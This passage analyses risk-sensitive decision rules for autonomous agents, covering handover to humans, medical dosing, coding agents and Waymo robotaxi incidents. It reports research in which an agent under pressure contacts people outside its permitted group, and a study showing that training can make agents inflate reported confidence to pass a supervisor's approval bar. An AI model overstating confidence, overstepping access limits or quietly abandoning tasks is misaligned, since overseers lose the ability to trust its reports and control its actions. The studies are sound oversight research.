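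The arguments for averaging mostly don't address this problem. Zhao limits his argument to cases that break no moral constraint, including constraints on actively imposing a risk of harm. Thoma says in her seminar talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents* that she is setting aside how risks are distributed between people. That distribution particularly worries contractualists, who think a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects.

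Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains why individuals can still be at risk when the total is safe. Suppose each of the 10,000 returns belonged to a different person. If we calculate each person's CVaR at α = 0.5 and add the results, "go" scores 60,000 and "slow" 70,000. If we add the returns first and then calculate the CVaR, "go" scores about 79,500. Adding the returns first makes the total predictable, but each person still faces a one-in-ten chance of a crash under "go".

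Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk requires the first calculation. He describes two lotteries that always pay the same total to two people, although both people prefer their own prospects in the second. Choosing the first lottery would be hard to justify to either of them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that we need only justify a level of caution to the people affected, and can then apply that level to total welfare. Mogensen is unpersuaded because this would still permit choosing the lottery that neither person prefers.

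When we don't know people's attitudes to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is near the limit of what is reasonable. With that weighting, "go" scores (5 × 6 + 10) / 6, or about 6.67, and the truck slows down. We hardly need this principle for the driver of the hidden car, who would want the truck to slow down even if they were risk-neutral, because "go" puts them in more danger and gives them no benefit.

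Defenders of averaging can correctly reply that a larger crash penalty would make even a risk-neutral truck slow down. But a larger penalty corrects how much the harm counts and does not account for who suffers it.

A better reply is that averaging sometimes benefits everyone. In the lane-changing case, suppose each of the three people in danger is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. Each has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in lane and about a 0.067% chance if it changes lanes. All three should prefer changing lanes, however cautious they are, because each faces only two outcomes, living or dying. Staying in lane to avoid risking two deaths at once protects none of them. This reply is weaker if the same people are always at the roadside, and it doesn't apply to the blocked corner, where the truck trades one group's safety for another group's time.

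Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system that works to the exposed person's advantage. The hidden driver may benefit from cheap deliveries, but she would get most of that benefit even if the trucks slowed down at blocked corners. The company would therefore have to show that the full-speed crossings themselves leave her better off.

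If the objection becomes a rule against every policy that is sure to produce a victim, it would also ban careful driving, which will kill somebody given enough journeys. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems both with judging policies only by people's prospects beforehand and with judging them only by what happens afterwards. He proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. On that view, a tiny risk from careful driving could be acceptable and a one-in-ten risk taken to save a few seconds unacceptable.

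### What this implies for the choice

Near risk-neutral optimisation suits agents that make many independent decisions with well-tested odds, where the people who bear the losses also share the gains. A company's warehouse robots clearly fit this description when they choose routes that occasionally make a parcel late. Rescue dispatch is a harder case, but lives are at stake whichever option the machine chooses, which is a strong reason to prefer a policy that saves more of them.

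Caution in each decision makes more sense when an agent acts for one person who has few chances to recover, as with retirement savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a cautious client may object to a reckless investment even if it pays off. Caution in each decision also makes sense when the danger falls on outsiders, as at the blocked corner. If copies of an agent can fail together, the designer should also apply a cautious measure to the whole fleet, and could release new software to a few trucks at a time.

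Neither judging risk per decision nor judging it across a fleet supports a hard operating limit by itself. A truck that applies CVaR at α = 0.5 to each crossing would still cross if a clean crossing returned more than 11.25, while a risk-neutral fleet would cross if it returned more than about 8.9.

The case for a limit has to come from elsewhere. One source is a moral constraint on how much danger an agent may impose on people who don't benefit, which would cap each person's chance of harm. The other is the possibility of a shared mistake. If the fleet's model is wrong about blocked corners, every copy will repeat the error, but a speed cap based on separate braking tests would still limit the damage. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a milder restriction, in which developers follow each user's attitude to risk but rule out reckless settings.

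## How fallbacks and human supervisors change the choice

A limit that stops the truck at blocked corners helps only if whatever takes over does better than the truck would have done. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out the condition for an agent that can pass a decision to an expert. It should hand over when

$$E[\text{loss} \mid \text{agent acts}] > E[\text{loss} \mid \text{expert acts}] + c.$$

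The expert's expected loss includes the expert's mistakes, and $c$ covers the delay and the expert's time. Designers who prefer a risk measure can compare risk scores instead of expected losses.

Handing over to a person can help more in situations where the truck is less uncertain. Suppose the truck can call a person who sees the same camera pictures, and the delay lowers the return by 0.5. At the blocked corner, one crossing in ten still ends in a crash, because the person can't see any more than the truck can. At some roadworks, a handwritten sign shows a detour. The truck misreads it 4% of the time and the person 0.5% of the time, and a misreading gives a return of −10, the same as a crash.

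| Situation | Variance if the truck acts | Average if the truck acts | Average if the person acts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked corner | 36 | 8 | 7.5 | Truck |
| Handwritten sign | 15.4 | 9.2 | 9.4 | Person |

A rule that calls the person whenever the variance exceeds 25 gets both cases wrong. A more cautious objective doesn't fix this. Under CVaR at α = 0.5, the person's advantage at the sign grows from 0.2 to 0.9, but calling them to the corner still loses 0.5.

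Thresholds on risk work when the fallback has the same value in every situation. Lin and colleagues give the classic case, a rule Chow published in 1970. If a classifier can decline to answer for a fixed penalty λ, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, it should answer whenever its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. Stopping at a quiet junction is close to this case, which may be one reason the uncertainty threshold did well in the truck simulation.

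Elsewhere, designers need to estimate how much a handover would change the result. Lin and colleagues point out that two moments in a task can carry the same risk of failure even when a quick question would prevent failure at one and nothing would prevent it at the other. This estimate requires data on the supervisor as well as the agent. The training method also matters. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common methods based on the agent's confidence can miss the best handover rule even with unlimited data.

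### Advice and automatic dosing in intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors disagree about the best doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, Festor and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to recommend these doses and to report uncertainty due to chance separately from uncertainty due to ignorance. They used Clements and colleagues' method, which compares several networks.

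They first checked the estimates in two small grid worlds. The first had no randomness, but the team removed almost all the training data about its central square, and the estimate of ignorance was high there, as expected. In the second, the agent walked along a cliff while wind pushed it towards the edge with 20% probability at each step. The estimate of chance was highest far from the goal, where the most steps remained in which the wind could blow the agent off. The estimate of ignorance was highest near the goal, in squares the agent had seldom reached because it kept falling.

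The team then used records of intensive-care patients, simplified to 752 patient states and 25 dose combinations, with a new choice every four hours. Ignorance was generally low in the states the agent visited often, with high values only in rarer ones. The team also sketched a screen for clinicians that shows the recommended dose, a confidence score based on ignorance and a separate estimate of how variable the patient's outcome is. Clinicians would give the advice little weight when confidence is low, and watch the patient closely when variability is high, even if the advice is good. Festor and colleagues did not test the screen on clinicians or the doses on patients.

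When a system only advises, a clinician makes every decision. A limit on how much outcomes may vary by chance would then do harm, because the system would withhold recommendations for the least predictable patients, whom the clinician still has to treat. It is better to show the best dose and how much its outcomes vary. When the system has too little information, it can report this or withhold the recommendation.

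Automatic dosing needs stricter rules because nobody checks each dose. The agent has to hand over to a human when it knows too little to predict a dose's effects, and doctors can set maximum doses that don't depend on its estimates. But it can't stop treatment just because the outcome depends on chance, since a sick patient gets worse without treatment. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of surviving with a drug and a 5% chance without it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the variance is 0.24 with the drug and about 0.05 without it. A variance limit of 0.2 would therefore forbid the drug and leave the patient with a 95% chance of dying.

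A very cautious risk measure does badly here too. At α = 0.1, CVaR is 0 for both options, because the worst tenth of outcomes are all deaths either way. CVaR favours the drug only when α is above 0.4, while the average clearly favours it. A sensible fallback for a dosing machine would be to continue a standard treatment protocol while an alarm calls a clinician.

Festor and colleagues also suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the most uncertain patients and leave the others "under the care" of the AI. The handover condition counts against choosing patients by uncertainty alone, because a patient whose decline is quite predictable may be the one a clinician could help most.

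### Handing over now or later

A patient's treatment involves many decisions, so a system also has to choose when to call for help. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare handing over now with waiting one more step. Their system hands over when

$$P\big(V_{\text{wait}} < V_{\text{now}} - c\big) > \tau.$$

$V_{\text{now}}$ is the expected total reward if the expert makes this decision, and $V_{\text{wait}}$ is the expected total if the system makes it. Both allow for later handovers. The designers choose the cost $c$ and the threshold $\tau$.

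To estimate the probability, the system uses past records to build many plausible models of how patients respond. It works backwards from the end of treatment in each model and counts the models in which handing over now is better. If handing over is better in 70 models out of 100 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the system hands over.

| Test | System alone | Expert alone | Both, with handovers | Decisions handed over |
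|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, change to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, different first-line drugs | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination can beat the expert because each makes the decisions they are better at. The scores of 14.8 and 14.1 are too close to tell apart given their margins of error, and the "expert" in the diabetes test was another learned policy. The scores also don't account for the expert's time. Looking ahead mattered in the HIV tests. In the first, a version that considered only the immediate reward scored 9.7 instead of 14.8.

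Joshi and colleagues also broke down the uncertainty at handover by source. In one sample run of the artificial problem and one of the diabetes simulator, about 99% of it came from chance. Handing over was still worthwhile because the expert chose better treatments, even though they were no better at predicting chance outcomes. At the blocked corner, by contrast, the person has no better action to offer. A high level of chance therefore doesn't show whether a handover will help.

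The timing of a call for help matters just as much on the road. If a person needs eight seconds to understand a scene, a truck travelling at 15 metres per second covers 120 metres in that time. The truck has to call well before the junction or stop before calling. For later work on the same problem, Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 extension to tasks where early errors are irreversible, and clinical models that learn to recommend or defer in under-represented specialties.

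### When a question can settle the uncertainty

Software agents built on language models plan and carry out tasks, using tools to search files, run code or send email. Suppose a user tells one to delete "the old test database", and there are two. The agent can't learn from more training which one the user means. Lin and colleagues class such unclear instructions as aleatoric, meaning due to chance, and recommend asking the user. For missing facts, they recommend searching. But nothing in this example is random, because the user knows the answer and the agent can get it by asking.

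Whether an agent should ask the user depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. Suppose the agent thinks one database is 70% likely to be the right one. Success scores 1 and interrupting the user subtracts 0.4, so asking scores 0.6. If the task is to delete the database and deleting the wrong one scores −20, guessing averages −5.3, so the agent should ask. If the agent is just as unsure but the user only wants a list of the database's contents, and a wrong guess scores −0.2, guessing averages 0.64 and is slightly better than asking.

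Current agents seem to ask questions much more in response to missing information than to danger. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested them on vague instructions for running software systems. If an instruction didn't name its target, an agent could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. Agents weren't prompted to ask by the risk of damaging more of the system, because no particular fact was missing. A designer who wants agents to ask before every destructive command therefore has to require it.

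How often an agent asked also depended on the deployment. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside one control program and 10.5% inside another, where it more often did a trial run and stopped without asking. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and went ahead in 83%. When agents stopped, they hardly ever refused outright. They either asked or left the task undone without asking, and leaving it undone is a poor fallback if the user assumes the job is finished.

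Better methods can help agents decide when to ask questions and which ones to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary questions. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. When every method was limited to five questions, it beat the others with all four agents tested. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

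These tests provide little evidence about how much an agent's questions burden the user. The simulated user in *ClarEval* (2026) answers by matching questions to preset keywords, so the test doesn't model a user losing patience. *LHAW* (2026) concludes that agents lack a robust way to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption, but it doesn't quantify the burden of an interruption.

Asking also fails if nobody gives a useful answer. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) had an agent send client updates for a simulated Hong Kong asset management firm. Only 14 of the 415 people in the firm's records were eligible to receive them. A simulated manager sent six messages pressing for more recipients and answered any question evasively.

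When the agent's instructions named the eligible group, it contacted people outside that group in 4 of 15 runs according to the paper's results table, or 2 according to its summary. When the instructions didn't name the group, the agent contacted people outside it in 13 of 15 runs, and in one run it wrote to 220 people. Controls such as restricted access to the records or a check before each action prevented unlawful contact in every run. Most of the evidence comes from one model, but it suggests that writing down a limit can matter more than the agent's ability to recognise uncertainty.

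### Confidence that rises as the task goes wrong

An agent could also hand over control when its own confidence falls below a set value. Lin and colleagues tested whether that confidence is reliable enough for this by asking agents at every step how likely they were to succeed. Two models answered 300 questions that needed several searches, with at most six steps each. Two others did household chores in a text simulation, with at most 50 steps. The table compares stated confidence with the eventual success rate of the runs still in progress, in percentage points.

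| Model and task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four models were far too confident late in a run, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 reports. Averaging over all steps hid this pattern in the Qwen models, because their early underconfidence offset some of their later overconfidence.

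On the chores, the number of steps taken predicted failure much better than stated confidence did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the step count scored 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed. On the questions, stated confidence ranked Gemini's runs better than the step count did, but its probabilities were much less accurate.

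A simple limit, such as calling a person after 30 steps, could therefore work better on long chores than a confidence threshold, but the call would still come late. The first mistake typically came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both models' stated confidence in the mistaken action was around 85%. Only 10% of those Qwen runs and 8% of those Llama runs went on to succeed.

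Designers also can't calculate the chance of finishing a task by multiplying the agent's confidence at each step. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, where multiplying gives 25%. If one coin toss decides whether both succeed or both fail, the true chance is 50%. If the toss instead decides which one succeeds and the other fails, the true chance is zero.

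### Why a confidence bar rewards overstatement

These agents gained nothing by overstating their confidence. That changes if a supervisor approves only actions above a stated level and training rewards the agent for getting approval. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent with a true chance of success $p$ that reports a confidence $r$. It pays a penalty of $w_C(r-p)^2$ for misreporting and earns $w_A R$ if the supervisor lets it act. With a bar at $r_{\min}$, an agent below the bar does better by overstating whenever

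$$w_A R > w_C (r_{\min} - p)^2.$$

Suppose $w_C = 1$, approval is worth 0.09 and the agent must report at least a 90% chance of success to get it. An agent with a 70% chance loses 0.04 by claiming 90% and gains 0.09 from approval, a net gain of 0.05. Claiming 90% gives a net gain for any true chance between 60% and 90%. The agent can make false reports without intending to deceive, because training can push it towards whatever reports bring the highest reward.

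A supervisor who knows these numbers can set the bar to allow for them. If a real standard of 60% is good enough, a bar of 90% lets through exactly the right tasks, even though many of the reports are false. But a real standard of 90% would need a bar of 120%, which is impossible. A bar can enforce a real standard of at most 70% here, so the method fails where people most need reliability.

The *trilemma* is that an agent whose best actions sometimes fall below the bar can do only two of three things: always choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly, and act without being stopped. An honest agent can either attempt the hard tasks and accept refusals, or choose safer, less useful actions that clear the bar. A dishonest agent can attempt everything by inflating its reported confidence. Lovén and colleagues tested the theory by drawing several answers from language models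 and keeping the one that scored best. Their five predictions held across 540 configurations, and again in two more families of models.

Supervisors can catch overstatement by comparing reports with results, but small exaggerations take many tasks to detect. At error rates of 5%, the paper's formula gives about 150 tasks to detect a report that is 20 points too high, and about 2,400 for one that is 5 points too high. Ordinary calibration checks can miss overstatement altogether. An agent that succeeds on 92% of tasks and claims 92% every time will pass such a check and meet a 90% threshold without indicating which tasks are risky.

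Lovén and colleagues offer two solutions. The supervisor can fix the rules in advance, enforce honest reports and send tasks below the confidence threshold to a competent person or system. Alternatively, a separate critic can report the agent's confidence and be rewarded for accuracy but not for approving tasks. The critic needs the same information as the agent, and the tasks it blocks go undone unless someone else takes them. Both solutions take some autonomy from the agent. The simulated truck already resembles the critic design, because training adjusts its predicted returns only to match what happens and never rewards apparent certainty.

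### Optimising inside a cap

Some designs let an agent pursue its goal freely within boundaries set for its deployment. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one for company software. A profile fixes which data and tools an agent may use, how much it may spend and which actions need a person's approval. An agent that checks invoices might read them freely but need approval to flag a large payment.

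If one agent calls another, the second works under the stricter of their two profiles and can use only the tools allowed to both, so that an agent can't get round a limit by delegating. If an agent has spent much of its budget and produced nothing, the system makes it save a draft or partial result for a person to take over. In the evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke the rules, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks. The system therefore failed to intervene in about one violation in twenty, which would be too many if each one could delete a database.

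The caps in this design are mostly permissions and budgets, which people can check without estimating a probability. They don't help the agent choose between two permitted ways of doing a task. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses a risk measure for that choice. It represents the possible workflows as routes through a network, with a different agent responsible for each link. For example, a drone might reach a room through either of two other rooms, with a separately trained agent for each stretch. A route's loss is the worst loss on any of its links, which for the drone could be based on how close it comes to an obstacle.

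The algorithm looks for the route with the lowest VaR and can also estimate CVaR. It divides the risk among the links so that it doesn't have to test every route. With α = 10%, for example, it might allow the first agent a 4% chance of exceeding a given loss and the second 6%. The chance that either exceeds it is then at most 10%.

That bound holds even if the agents' failures are correlated, but the proof that the chosen route is close to the best assumes the failures are independent. In tests on game-like control tasks, the algorithm found the best routes and still worked when failures were moderately correlated. Language-model agents may be a harder case, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's starting point. Designers could include a route with a human check, but they would need to count the delay separately because the loss covers only harms.

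### Matching the rule to the deployment

The features of a deployment can favour different choices. An email can't be unsent, but an agent can usually wait an hour before sending it, so requiring confirmation does little harm. A dosing machine may have a skilled clinician nearby but can't safely pause until they arrive. The table treats each feature separately, so designers have to weigh them together.

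| Feature | In this deployment | Rule it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Available, as for a truck at the line | Operating limit | An unnecessary stop costs only time |
| Safe stop | Missing, as for a patient with sepsis | Risk measure that also scores the fallback | Doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice |
| Time to respond | Minutes or more | Handover to a person | They can understand the case before they act |
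| Time to respond | Seconds | Automatic fallback or a very early call | A late handover leaves nobody in control |
| Supervisor's skill | Sees more or chooses better than the agent | Handover where that advantage exceeds the cost | The person improves the result |
| Supervisor's skill | Same view and no better options | Risk measure or automatic stop | Calling them adds delay without reducing danger |
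| Reversibility | Mistakes are cheap to undo | Risk measure close to the average | Frequent checks cost more than they save |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are permanent | Hard limit or required confirmation | Agents are often confident when they make their first mistake |
| Chance to retrain | Designers can collect the missing data | Temporary limit on unfamiliar situations | They can lift it once the agent has learned |
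| Chance to retrain | The agent has to stay as it is | Learned handover rule around the agent | It works around weak spots that nobody can fix |

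## What robotaxi services do when conditions become uncertain

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of operating limits on public roads. Waymo runs more than 3,000 of them in over a dozen American metropolitan areas. Its cars operate within an operational design domain, the set of conditions they were designed for, and Waymo has filed a map of the northern California part with the state. Floods, roadworks and power cuts can bring a car to the limits of that domain during a trip, with a passenger inside and traffic behind.

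When conditions become uncertain, a robotaxi can stop, carry on more carefully or ask for help. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives advice, such as a path to follow, while the car still steers and brakes. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes over a wireless link.

### Why a stop can be dangerous

Engineers call this kind of stop a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. It should end in a *minimal risk condition*, which the SAE J3016 standard defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

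The term "minimal risk" can mislead. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stopped car may still pose more risk than people accept. A car that brakes without analysing its surroundings isn't minimising risk, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe. SAE J3016 gives stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

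Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are travelling at 15 metres per second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. Both cars can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the robotaxi brakes that hard, the driver behind needs a gap of 22.5 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes half as hard, a gap of about 7 metres is enough, but the robotaxi travels 37.5 metres before it stops instead of about 19. That may be too far if there are workers or deep water ahead.

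Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remotely operated vehicles, likewise calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

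A car with a strict operating limit still has to make decisions under uncertainty, such as where and how hard to brake, and a risk measure is a natural way to make them.

### Limits based on the ability to stop

Brettin and colleagues also describe how a remote driver can make matters worse. A car reaches roadworks outside its design domain, and a remote driver takes over. If the connection fails partway through, the car's behaviour is undefined, because its own software was never meant to handle roadworks. It could hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

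Operators currently decide where to allow remote driving mainly by network quality. Backup connections help, but the manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose limiting the vehicle to places where a dedicated on-board system could bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition on its own. A lost connection would then end the trip without putting anyone in unreasonable danger.

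This limit depends on the fallback, not on how uncertain the situation is. It could allow a chaotic street with plenty of room to pull over but rule out a quiet motorway bridge with no hard shoulder. That seems right insofar as the danger is being unable to stop. But the limit may exclude the narrow roadworks where a remote driver would be most useful. The on-board system must also perceive roadworks well enough to stop safely in them, and perceiving them is part of what the car's main software couldn't do.

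### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and takes turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before going. These requests spiked during the power cut and created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams.

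Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. An example with invented numbers shows why they could fail in a large one. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment. On average, ten cars need help at once. If they need help independently of one another, 20 staff can help every car immediately more than 99.8% of the time. A power cut raises the chance to 10% for every car, so about 100 need help at once and 80 of them have to wait. To help them all immediately, the company would need 100 staff, about 90 of whom would normally have nothing to do. A trial with 20 cars and 20 staff would not have revealed the problem.

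The power cut showed how risk can be correlated across a fleet. The handover rule weighs the benefit of a person's judgement against the delay in getting it. During the power cut, that delay depended on how many other cars were requesting help, which no car could work out from its own view of the junction.

Waymo gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively". This makes sense if staff nearly always approved what the car already planned to do. If they often corrected it, the change trades some safety for speed. Waymo hasn't said how often staff made corrections, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made the cars less safe.

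Another solution would be for a car to pull over if it got no answer within, say, a minute. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Apparently, then, many of the cars had a better option than standing in traffic, but they used it only after the company intervened.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticised the company's approach. In Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the complaint is partly about definitions.

 

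Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A level 4 system has to manage its own fallback, while a level 3 system can rely on a person. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks it is arguably better labelled level 3.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear them, staff may have to move one car before another can go, which is hard if the system treats each request separately. Smith speculated that the industry lacks good ways to sort and assign requests when there are more than staff can handle. In its account, Waymo confirmed the backlog but didn't describe how staff dealt with it. The company promised better emergency planning with the city and said it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars.

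### When standing still counts as a cost

Making cars more decisive can also be dangerous, as an earlier fault showed. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hit. The repaired software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

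A similar fault appeared on freeways. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the roadworks or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

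Both faults are evidence against deciding everything by a single weighing of costs. The designers had good reasons to discourage blocking a bus or hitting freeway debris, but the software gave those concerns too much weight in situations where a firm rule should have taken priority. A ranked list of rules, like Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks, would address this, but it would not help a car that fails to detect that it has entered roadworks.

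### California's freeway ban

Waymo restricted its own freeway driving on 19 May, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

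California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, in an order that became public on 17 November. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones, according to the ABC News article *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, but the DMV has given no timetable.

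*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which lets it gather the evidence it needs to get the ban lifted.

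Waymo replied that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even if the three cars on Highway 101 counted as independent trials, their incursions without a collision would be consistent with a collision rate as high as 63% per incursion. The company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Those figures are much more relevant to whether its cars should be on the road at all, but they are averages over all its driving without a person at the wheel. Roadworks make up little of that driving, so a car can be dangerous in them and still have an excellent average.

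The main change in November was that Waymo now has to convince a regulator, whereas in June it decided for itself that its repair was good enough. Anybody can check whether the cars obey the new limit, because it is easy to see whether a car is on a freeway. A ban on roadworks alone would have been narrower, but the cars could have obeyed it only by recognising roadworks, and their ability to do that was in doubt. The disadvantage of the freeway ban is that it also covers stretches without roadworks, and sends those trips onto streets with junctions and pedestrians.

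Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by the safety researcher Philip Koopman and colleagues to divide a design domain into many smaller ones, each with its own driving behaviour. On an icy road, for instance, the car would drive more slowly and carefully. This could replace some bans with different levels of caution, but the car would again need to identify which set of conditions it was in.

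### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Slowing down helps little if the car still enters deep water, where it can lose control.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems and, as an interim remedy, limited where and when its cars could drive. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This was meant to keep them from reaching flood water, so they wouldn't have to judge its depth. Waymo also suspended its San Antonio service for weeks, its longest shutdown up to then, according to The Washington Times (2026). A permanent remedy was still in development on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged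 the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

Cars had trouble with water again on 18 November, when a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Another car was out of action on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry. Waymo paused the whole service at about 11 a.m.

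In April the car kept driving when it should have stopped, and on Oak Street the car blocked traffic by stopping. Both problems would have been avoided if the car had been parked. Stopping was probably the less harmful of the two, since a traffic jam is better than a car that keeps moving when it shouldn't.

Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. On Sunday 22 November, it announced that it would pause its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. the next day, citing forecasts of a severe storm and king tides, the highest tides of the year. The company said it was acting "proactively" (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie said Waymo had agreed to pause (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026), so the city may have influenced the decision.

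The pause probably caused less disruption than it would have in an ordinary week, because officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel. But some people still had to travel, and if they drove themselves through the storm, the pause moved part of the risk to them rather than removing it.

### Who applies the limit, and when

These events involve limits from several sources, which differ most in how early they apply and how much they cover.

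| Who applies the limit | Example | Trigger | When it applies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Freeway ban, 11 November | Repeated incidents | Days after the latest incident | Covers safe stretches as well |
| Company, in advance | Storm pause, 23 November | Weather forecast | Before cars meet the danger | Stops trips on streets that stay dry |
| Company, during the event | Pauses on 20 December and 18 November | Cars already causing jams | After the first cars are stuck | Stranded cars still need clearing |
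| Car | Stop at the water on Oak Street | The car's own sensors | On the spot | The car may stop in a bad place or miss the danger |

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 also allow limits that take effect faster. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced these rules. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates. A cap on fleet size is an unusual operating limit because it doesn't make individual cars safer. It would still have helped in the power cut, since fewer cars would have sent fewer requests.

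The cases support limits that apply before a car reaches the danger, as long as the danger can be foreseen. Forecasters can predict a storm a day ahead and road authorities know about planned closures, but the power cut came without warning. For events like that, the car needs a fallback that still works when every other car is using it too.

### The crashes that stopping prevented

All of this evidence is lopsided. People film robotaxis that block streets, and reporters write about them, but when a car avoids a crash by stopping, there is nothing to film. The record therefore shows many of the problems that stopping causes and almost none of its benefits, so we can't use it to judge whether Waymo's cars stop too often.

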